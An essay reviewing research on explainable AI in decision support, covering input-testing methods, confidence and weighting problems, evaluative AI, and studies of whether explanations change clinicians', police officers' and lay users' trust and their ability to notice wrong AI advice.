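One response is to test combinations of inputs. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, which is too many for an officer to test with sliders during an attack, but software could easily test them all and warn the officer when two inputs interact. The officer would then be relying on a summary of tests that the tool's designer chose and the software ran, whereas part of the appeal of testing was that users could see for themselves.

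Changing an input can also create an impossible case, such as Mase and colleagues' example of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. The model was not trained on patients like this, so its answer is unreliable and may be meaningless. Mase and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others showing that an algorithm can treat real people unfairly and still pass as fair, because two leading explanation methods also test it on unrealistic people. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises checking which inputs depend on each other before using such methods.

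Some methods keep the tests realistic. Mase and colleagues use only observed cases, and compare a person with others who are similar in some respects. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, allow new cases but restrict them. In one of their methods, they estimate each input from all the others and vary only the part that the others don't predict. They also work with each value's position in the data rather than the value itself, so no input can leave the range that real cases cover. With two strongly correlated inputs, ordinary shuffling produced points far from any real case, while this method kept the new points among the real ones.

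These methods measure how much an input matters to a model, so designers would have to adapt them for a user with one patient or one alarm. For example, a slider for systolic pressure could stop at the diastolic value. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers look for combinations that nobody has seen before. Blocking tests of unfamiliar cases would make a tool of little use against them, but allowing those tests without a warning would present guesses as findings. A sensible compromise is to run the test and tell the user how far the case is from anything in the training data.

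### When the confidence or the weights are wrong

Even realistic tests show only how the advice responds to changes, not whether the system's confidence is justified. Suppose the software estimates a 10% chance that the malware will escape isolation. With equal weights, isolating is then worth about 0.64, and the officer correctly prefers it to monitoring. But if the real chance is 70%, isolating is worth only about 0.55, and monitoring would have been better. The officer has done everything that Kott and colleagues ask and still made a mistake because the opaque system's estimate was wrong.

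The best reply is that people can check a system's confidence against its results without knowing how it works inside. If a system reported 90% confidence 200 times and was right only 150 times, its operators know to read "90%" as 75%. This works for radiology departments that see thousands of similar scans, but less well for rare attacks, and a good record against last year's malware may not carry over to this year's.

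Weights raise a different problem because they reflect what people care about. Suppose the mission commander sets *w* at 0.3 and the head of security sets it at 0.8. Given the scores in the table, the commander should monitor the application and the head of security should disable it. A system that averages their weights gets 0.55 and recommends isolating the application, which both rank second. That may be a good compromise, but if the screen shows only the recommendation, nobody learns that the two disagree about how much risk to the mission is acceptable.

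The method easily exposes such disputes if someone runs it separately for each person's weights. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends working through the trade-offs with a group of experts and decision-makers to see how robust the choice is. An explanation of how the AI detected the intrusion would not reveal the dispute. The danger is greatest when a supplier sets the weights in advance and users mistake them for technical settings.

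*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that people who agree on the weights can still get different rankings if they scale the scores differently. Suppose an analyst in the cyberattack example keeps the same facts and weights but rescales the scores so that the worst option on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 1. At *w* = 0.65, isolating originally scored higher than disabling, by 0.665 to 0.655. After rescaling, disabling scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.63.

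The British guidance addresses this with swing weighting. The analyst asks how much the gap between the best and worst options on containment matters compared with the gap on continuity, rather than how important containment is in general. The weights apply only to those options and scales, so the analyst should ask again before using them for another incident.

### Evidence instead of recommendations

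Some explanation researchers share Kott and colleagues' aims but also question whether the AI should make a recommendation at all. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, complains that current systems recommend one answer and then justify it. If the user is not convinced, the system has little else to offer. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses which options to explore and the system gives evidence for and against each.

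In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system narrows them down to three and lets the doctor explore each one. The lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. To support this design, Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who stuck to one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best performers formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it.

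This is close to what Kott and colleagues want from testing. Miller rates five approaches to decision support, including models that are interpretable by design, and concludes that none of them, not even evaluative AI, helps people work out how much the outcomes matter to those affected. Decision analysis does that through its weights, but a containment score of 0.7 gives the officer no evidence for or against that score. Evaluative AI is meant to supply such evidence, so it would combine well with decision analysis.

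Some clinicians would also prefer evidence to advice. One intensive care doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system", and wanted to see the data and decide. Kott and colleagues' version of "actionable" centres on a recommendation, which would be a drawback for this doctor. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for airline pilots' decisions, groups Miller's idea with several others that help people reason forward from the situation rather than backward from the machine's answer.

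Miller's approach has some experimental support. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared it with giving people a recommendation and with giving them only an explanation. People who received evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely than people given a recommendation to reject the AI when it was right. These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for Kott and colleagues' proposal, since the experiments did not test its combination of input changes, stated confidence and weighted criteria.

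Weighing evidence also takes effort. Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and recommends the approach for important decisions that come up rarely and allow time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise predicts that the extra effort will be worthwhile only when the decision-maker has time to explore the options. A doctor looking at a skin lesion usually has that time, but an officer facing a fast-moving cyberattack may not.

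Kott later stopped leaving such decisions to the officer. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, describes software that detects malware on a vehicle or computer and responds by itself, sometimes within seconds. He compares a person who wants to intervene with a passenger in a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger should grab the wheel only if they are more likely than the car to avoid the collision, and a passenger who rarely drives any more probably isn't. Kott thinks people are even less likely to do better than the software in cyber-defence, where events move too fast and there is too much data for them to handle. This applies the premise about disagreement to a whole class of decisions instead of one case at a time.

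In this arrangement, people direct the software before and after an attack. They choose its goals and test cases, watch how it behaves, and adjust its goals, criteria and constraints without interrupting it. In the example, the officer would set the weight *w* in advance and revise it after seeing what the software did. Citing *Cybertrust* in support, Kott also recommends that the software show its users what it is doing, how it makes decisions and what information it used, which most people would call an explanation.

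## Do explanations make professionals trust AI more?

Kott and colleagues thought that trust comes more from repeated good experience with a system than from explanations. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled the results of 90 studies. People tended to trust AI more when it was more explainable, but the link was weak, with an average correlation of 0.196. Most of the studies used questionnaires, so they measured how much people said they trusted a system, not whether they made better decisions with it.

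### A weak and variable link

Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things don't tend to rise or fall together. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, here about 4%. The rest reflects other things that affect trust, such as the person, the task and how well the system performs.

Suppose researchers give explanations to half of a large group of doctors but not the other half. With a correlation of 0.196 between explanations and trust, about 58% of the doctors who got explanations would report more trust than the whole group's median, compared with 42% of the others. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they cite, anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

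The correlation also varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, which puts 95% of them between about 0.01 and 0.37 if they follow a bell curve. So in some settings people trust more explainable systems noticeably more, while in others explainability makes almost no difference. One likely reason is that explainability was defined very differently across the studies. Thirty used post hoc methods such as SHAP factor rankings, while 25 used models that were interpretable by design.

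The choice of studies limits the result too. Atf and Lewis searched for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 1,305 records and kept the 90 that reported the statistics they needed, such as the sample size and a correlation coefficient. They restricted the search to computer science and did not require participants to be professionals, so the average may not hold for doctors or police officers. They also describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through interviews and observation, which is hard to reconcile with their exclusion of interview studies that reported no statistics.

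A correlation that combines experiments and surveys cannot show that explanations cause trust. When researchers randomly assign explanations, they can attribute a difference in trust to the explanations. But when they ask people to rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, trust may affect the explainability ratings, because people who already like a system may also find it clearer.

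A higher correlation between explainability and trust would not necessarily be good. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. Their analysis covers both, so a higher correlation could simply mean that the explanations were more persuasive.

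### Reviews of studies with clinicians

Evidence about practising clinicians is more relevant to high-risk decisions, but there is less of it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies published by March 2023. In five studies, explanations increased trust, and in three they had no significant effect. In the other two, they could increase or decrease trust, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation.

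Several of the five positive results are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable tended to trust them more, but the survey doesn't show whether explainability increased trust or trust made the results seem more explainable. Evans and colleagues asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed while about 10% disagreed. But people sometimes misjudge what changed their minds, and such a question encourages agreement. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues did not clearly report how many clinicians they asked or how they measured trust.

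In a more demanding study, also in the review, Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians, about half of them radiologists, X-rays with and without marks on the image explaining the advice. The marks had little or no effect on how much the physicians trusted the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnoses.

Research has grown quickly since then. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, more than three quarters of them published from 2023 onwards. Thirty-three measured trust or confidence directly. Explanations raised it in 24 of these, had mixed effects in seven, had no effect in one and lowered it in one.

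This count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it gives a study of three clinicians the same weight as a study of a hundred and ignores how much trust rose. About two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias. The largest study had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts.

In 20 of the 51 studies, clinicians rated what they saw with no formal comparison, such as the same advice without an explanation. One survey of 97 clinicians found high trust in heat maps, but high ratings alone cannot show whether the clinicians would have trusted the system less without the heat maps. Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand explanations, as 27 ophthalmologists often did when they looked at six kinds of AI explanation.

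### An experiment on melanoma

A better test is to show the same professionals the same advice with and without explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues did this with 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training. The clinicians had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified images of skin.

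Chanda and colleagues designed the system to use features that dermatologists recognise, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two of these features. The explanation names the features and outlines the part of the image that most influenced the system when it detected each one.

In the experiment, clinicians diagnosed the same 15 images in three rounds at least two weeks apart, though the researchers did not tell them that the images were the same. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. In the last two rounds, they also rated their trust in each AI diagnosis from 1 to 10.

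Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased trust by 17.5%, but the average rating rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95, or roughly 3.5%. The larger number appears to be an average of the percentage changes in individual ratings, which gives rises more weight than falls. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 (100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (50%), the average change is a 25% increase, even though the average rating is still 3.

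The explanations may not account for all of even this small rise. The clinicians all did the rounds in the same order, so by the time they saw the explanations, they had already used the system once and were seeing the images for the third time. A control group that repeated the second round without explanations would have shown how much of the rise came from familiarity.

The explanations also indicated the system's confidence by describing its evidence for each feature as strong or as only "some evidence", but clinicians did not trust the uncertain diagnoses less. With explanations, their average trust was 6.95 for confident diagnoses and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Without explanations, the averages were 6.74 and 6.67, so trust in the uncertain diagnoses rose at least as much as trust in the confident ones. By Jacovi and Miller's standard, a good explanation should lower trust when that trust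 is unwarranted. These explanations raised trust slightly for both kinds of diagnosis, while the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy hardly changed.

Agreement with the AI mattered far more to clinicians' trust than explanations did. Across the second and third rounds, their average trust rating was 7.55 when the AI's diagnosis matched theirs and 4.80 when it did not. This 2.75-point gap is more than ten times the rise in trust that followed the explanations.

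When the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also tended to trust the AI more if it named the same features they had picked out in the first round (correlation 0.23). For harmless moles, the correlation was slightly negative. The AI usually explained that these moles were "melanoma simulators", meaning they only resemble melanomas, and many clinicians did not accept this as a reason.

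A system that uses only features dermatologists already know may miss patterns unknown to them, which was one of Kott and colleagues' objections to requiring explanations. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but consider it acceptable in melanoma detection. In their tests, the system was right 81% of the time and an ordinary neural network 80%, so the restriction did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

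### What professionals say about explanations

Interviews help to explain why professionals give so much weight to agreement. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, spoke to 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and another hospital specialist in Germany. They showed them a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure will suddenly get worse. Each participant saw three explanations of the same patient's result:

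- a SHAP chart with a bar for each blood value's contribution
- a table of counterfactuals, with changes in the blood values that would have altered the prediction
- a short rule stating which conditions were enough to produce the prediction.

Twelve of the 15 ranked the chart first. They liked its bars and colours, which let them take in the result quickly, although several needed help understanding what a SHAP value was. Ten said the chart fitted their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist said that the most important blood value "matches what I would have guessed at first glance".

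Haas and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them to know when to trust the system. Eleven commented favourably on the SHAP chart, 12 on the counterfactuals and seven on the rule. Nine also spoke favourably of what the chart conveyed about the accuracy of the prediction. This is worrying, because a SHAP chart contains no information about how often a model is right. It divides a prediction among the inputs, and can look plausible even when the prediction is wrong. The researchers had trained this model on only 173 sets of blood results and considered it unfit for clinical use. Participants who trusted it because its reasons looked familiar were judging the plausibility of the chart rather than the accuracy of the model.

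Familiar reasons are also a problem when two explanations of the same output differ, as explanations from different methods often do. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units about this. The participants looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, they saw the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. In the first case, one method gave most weight to the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm, and the other left that sign out. In the second, both methods included the sign but ranked it differently.

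The conflict did not greatly concern participants as long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor pointed out that in medicine, different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, and then find out what was wrong with the patient. Six of the 14 participants indicated that an accurate prediction mattered more to their trust than an accurate explanation.

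Their tolerance depends on the alerts being correct, as all of them were in the exercise. At the bedside, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is correct, and the explanation may be one of their few clues. If one method attributes the alert to falling blood pressure and another to the patient's temperature, a nurse who doubts the alert has no obvious way to choose between them. The interviews also concerned a desktop prototype, and none of the participants had used AI-driven decision support before, so they were predicting their own reactions. They expected explanations to be most useful to junior staff and in unfamiliar cases, and to matter less once a tool had proved reliable in practice.

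Staff at a South Carolina health care provider also treated explanations as something to consult when needed. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a mock-up to 16 people who care for patients with HIV, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The mock-up displayed three sample patients' risk of viral failure (when treatment no longer controls the virus) and the factors behind each estimate. Participants thought aloud as they used it and then gave interviews.

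Wu and colleagues conclude that staff wanted more explanation when the AI's estimate differed from their own. Their evidence is one participant, who would ask why the AI had called a patient high risk if they thought the risk was moderate, but otherwise might not look at the explanation. Looking at explanations mainly after a disagreement makes sense for busy staff, and it fits what physicians said about disagreement in the earlier interviews. But it doesn't prompt staff to check when they and the AI make the same mistake.

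Other participants wanted explanations to help them decide what to do. One said they would address a patient's lack of transport first if it accounted for half of the risk. Another wanted something to act on and said a risk figure alone was of little use because the patient's viral load already showed the risk. However, changing a factor that raised the model's estimate may not improve the patient's health, just as a higher credit limit does not make a borrower better able to repay a loan.

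The participants agreed mildly that the system was trustworthy, with average scores between 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5. But the model was not running during the sessions, and the researchers told participants that the risk levels on the screen were not real predictions for those patients. The scores can therefore only reflect how the system looked, how easy it was to use and what participants already thought of AI, not how well it predicts.

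### Police officers and a disputed system

Doctors can often find out later whether an AI's advice was right, for example from a biopsy. Police can rarely do this with predictive policing software, which uses crime data to suggest where officers should patrol. Many critics also object to the data, because police record more crime where they patrol more heavily. The software may then keep recommending the same neighbourhood whatever the real crime rate.

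*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of AI advice on where to patrol with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose an area to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw text, a visual display or both. The explanations covered the main factors, such as past crimes and the weather, as well as the system's confidence and a similar past case.

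Officers who saw both text and visuals reported the most trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But with 12 officers spread over four groups, one or two unusually trusting people could account for the difference. Among the 180 lay participants, explanations had no significant effect on stated trust. No format helped either group judge when to trust the AI. The researchers had to decide in advance which choice counted as correct in each round, because nobody can know for certain where a patrol would have been most useful.

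The officers' higher stated trust did not lead to better decisions. Trust and behaviour can also diverge when trust falls. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people saw an AI make errors. Their trust ratings fell, but their reliance on its advice fell by less.

The title of the policing paper comes from a participant's remark that even explanations would not help anyone trust a fundamentally biased system. Mehrotra and colleagues do not identify the speaker, but they link the remark to an officer who thought AI had no place in policing. That officer had rated their trust in such systems at 2 out of 10 beforehand and was in the group that saw no explanations. Most of the officers viewed predictive policing favourably, and the average rating on the same scale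 was 7.2. The study therefore provides little evidence of how explanations affect people who consider a system biased.

The reasoning behind the remark is stronger than the evidence for it. Suppose an explanation correctly states that the system recommended a neighbourhood mainly because of past crime records. An officer who thinks those records mostly reflect where police used to patrol will take this as a reason to doubt the recommendation. A better explanation of the same recommendation would not change that officer's mind, but evidence that the records match the real pattern of crime might.

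### When trust rises, stays the same or falls

Trust rose most clearly when professionals recognised the AI's reasons and could understand them quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Naiseh and colleagues of 41 medical practitioners who used AI advice on chemotherapy prescriptions. The practitioners found similar past cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than other explanations. They were also more inclined to accept advice that came with an explanation, but explanations did not help them spot wrong advice. In the imaging study of 118 non-experts, counterfactual images also produced more trust than heat maps.

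Explanations made little difference when people ignored them or learned nothing useful from them. In an earlier study by Naiseh and colleagues, some cancer doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations that delayed their decisions or seemed redundant. When 28 clinicians received progressively more detailed explanations of AI advice on breast cancer, their trust stayed the same and they found the explanations harder to understand. Difficult explanations do not always make people more sceptical. Twelve of the lay participants in the policing study said they followed the AI when an explanation was too difficult, because checking it was too much work.

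Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that complex or contradictory explanations can undermine trust, although the Australian clinicians accepted contradictions as long as the alerts were accurate. The one clear fall in trust in Ud Din and colleagues' review was among ten radiologists who used heat maps to look for prostate lesions on MRI scans. The maps often highlighted the wrong places, so the radiologists trusted the AI less. Their distrust was justified if the model had relied on the wrong part of the scan, but if it had relied on the lesion and the heat map misrepresented this, the explanation made them distrust a sound diagnosis.

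## Do explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong?

Explanations would make decisions safer if they led people to trust wrong advice less than right advice. To test this, researchers have to deliberately give people wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan did so with 457 hospital clinicians in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

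### An experiment with biased models

In an online survey, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

Each clinician saw nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the first two came without AI, the next six with an AI model's rating for each disease, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps on the X-rays in the AI cases.

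The ratings came from a sound model in three of the six AI cases and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. That model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

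Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows how the AI changed this.

| | AI ratings only | AI ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% (up 2.9 points) | 77.4% (up 4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (down 11.3 points) | 63.9% (down 9.1 points) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were about 2 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study leaves open whether heat maps help against bias. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without any AI.

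Most of the loss without heat maps came from lower specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The biased models led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have, and heat maps did little to prevent this.

A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might still prefer the heat maps. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the AI is as misleading as the biased models. Without heat maps, the AI improves average accuracy if 2.9(1 − *q*) > 11.3*q*, or when *q* is below about 20%. With heat maps, the condition is 4.4(1 − *q*) > 9.1*q*, or *q* below about 33%. These thresholds are rough, but they show that heat maps can look worthwhile on average and still leave clinicians poorly protected when the AI is wrong.

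The survey differed from hospital work in several ways. No real patient was at risk, the participants were younger than the average clinician, and half of the AI cases involved a biased model. The participants also treat patients rather than specialise in reading X-rays, so radiologists might have made better use of the heat maps.

A later experiment confirmed that wrong predictions make clinicians less accurate in this kind of case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. For the conditions that the AI usually got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without the AI's predictions and 50% of the time with them.

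In another group, the software hid the wrong predictions and told clinicians that it was leaving the decision to them. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians withheld necessary treatment more often than they did without AI. The researchers could identify the wrong predictions only because they already knew the diagnoses. Clinicians who rely on an explanation to notice errors have a harder task, because the wrong advice stays on the screen and nobody has marked it as wrong.

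Training may not be enough either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence for this kind of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs.

### What a heat map leaves out

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' heat maps in the *JAMA* study highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team expected clinicians to notice. In one example from the University of Michigan, the map highlighted areas outside the lungs of a patient who did not have pneumonia, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

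To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that the model may be using age as a shortcut, and conclude that its pneumonia rating has little support. They still have to diagnose the patient after that. A clinician who misses any of the first three steps is left with a high pneumonia rating and a map that seems to support it.

Most errors would be harder to spot, because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the output, not whether the model drew the right conclusion from them. Suppose a model highlights a cloudy patch in the lower left lung and diagnoses pneumonia, but the patch is fluid from heart failure. The model has used the right part of the image but reached the wrong diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis of pneumonia could come with the same map.

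| Highlighted area | If the diagnosis is right | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cloudy patch in the lung | The clinician has a reason to accept good advice | The clinician has a reason to accept bad advice |
| Bone outside the lung | The clinician has a reason to reject good advice | The clinician has a reason to reject bad advice |

The map exposes an error only in the bottom right case. Clinicians may also discount a badly placed map because heat maps are often inaccurate. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports a comparison in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease on X-rays. If maps often miss the lesion even when the diagnosis is right, clinicians have some reason to ignore one that highlights the wrong area.

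### The "false hope" argument

Computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a broader case against explanations in 2021, calling current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise and answer their argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general. They doubt that explanations help with individual decisions, because users often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense and have to fall back on intuition.

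Ghassemi had already argued that explanations could make matters worse. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of her 2020 talk, describes research in which medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but were just as influenced by it. She also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box. That result is a problem for models that are interpretable by design as well as for post hoc explanations.

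Ghassemi would still use explanations to audit models for bias. An auditor can look at hundreds of heat maps and notice that a pneumonia model keeps highlighting bone in older patients. A clinician who sees only one of those maps can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. For individual decisions, Ghassemi thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs.

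Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so when a heat map highlights what a doctor recognises as a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Health records are different because each input, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning. If an explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless but the doctor finds the result worrying, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the prediction.

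They also compare explanations with p-values, which researchers often misunderstand but still use. In their view, the remedy for misuse is better training and design. They accept that post hoc explanations can be unfaithful and, like Rudin, prefer models that are interpretable by design.

Explanations could plausibly help people notice some errors. If someone types a glucose level of 25 instead of 5 and the model predicts a diabetic emergency, a factor ranking with glucose at the top would lead the doctor to the mistake. But if the model is wrong because nobody recorded a drug the patient took that morning, the drug won't appear in the ranking.

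Meaningful inputs can also reassure people too easily. Some of the German clinicians who saw a SHAP chart of named blood values took it as a sign that the prediction was accurate. Cinà and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment, so we don't know how often named values would help doctors catch real errors.

### When explanations persuade

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped people make better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much better than its users, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow it improves their accuracy.

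Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their experiments involved 1,626 online workers and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the LSAT answers.

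For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw explanations of the answer reached 88%. In all of the tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

Two opposite effects produced this result. In the beer and LSAT tasks, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, if a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI explains its answer by highlighting only the praise, a reader may stop before the complaint. When researchers asked a sample of participants how they had used the AI, 29 described using explanations to read faster and 17 to check the AI's reasoning.

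The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help and so learned to rely on it less. But the tasks differed in other ways, and the researchers had not designed the experiment to test this idea.

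The researchers also tried to discourage blind agreement by showing arguments for the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Averages across many experiments

The combined results of multiple experiments also looked discouraging at first. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread between scores.

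People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

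Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments by Cabrera and others. In a bird identification task, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In a fake review task, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone managed only 55% and the combination 69%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI has made a mistake. If so, people's own expertise provides much of the help in spotting errors that designers hope explanations will provide.

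The null result for explanations could hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice, like those in the beer reviews, because the analysis looked at overall performance, where such effects can cancel out. Measures such as RAIR and RSR would reveal them. Raees and Papangelis looked at studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, and found that attempts to improve it had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

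Later work makes the 2024 result look less conclusive. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that explanations were associated with better joint performance when people also received feedback on their answers, and with worse performance when they did not.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since covered 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results. People with AI still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

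That association does not show that explanations help people catch errors. The gains over people alone were also larger when the AI performed better than they did, and an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would raise accuracy then too. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many ways.

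### The cost of checking

Averages also mix explanations that are easy to check with ones that are hard to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this difference explains many of the disappointing results. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer without checking.

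A simplified version of the idea fits in one line. Let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that checking leads the person to correct the error, *B* the benefit of correcting it, and *C* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if:

*e* × *d* × *B* > *C*

An explanation can change this calculation by raising *d* or lowering *C*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would discover the mistake.

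The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones (50 squares by 50). Following a highlighted path saves almost no effort in a small maze but a great deal in a large one, which takes a long time to solve alone.

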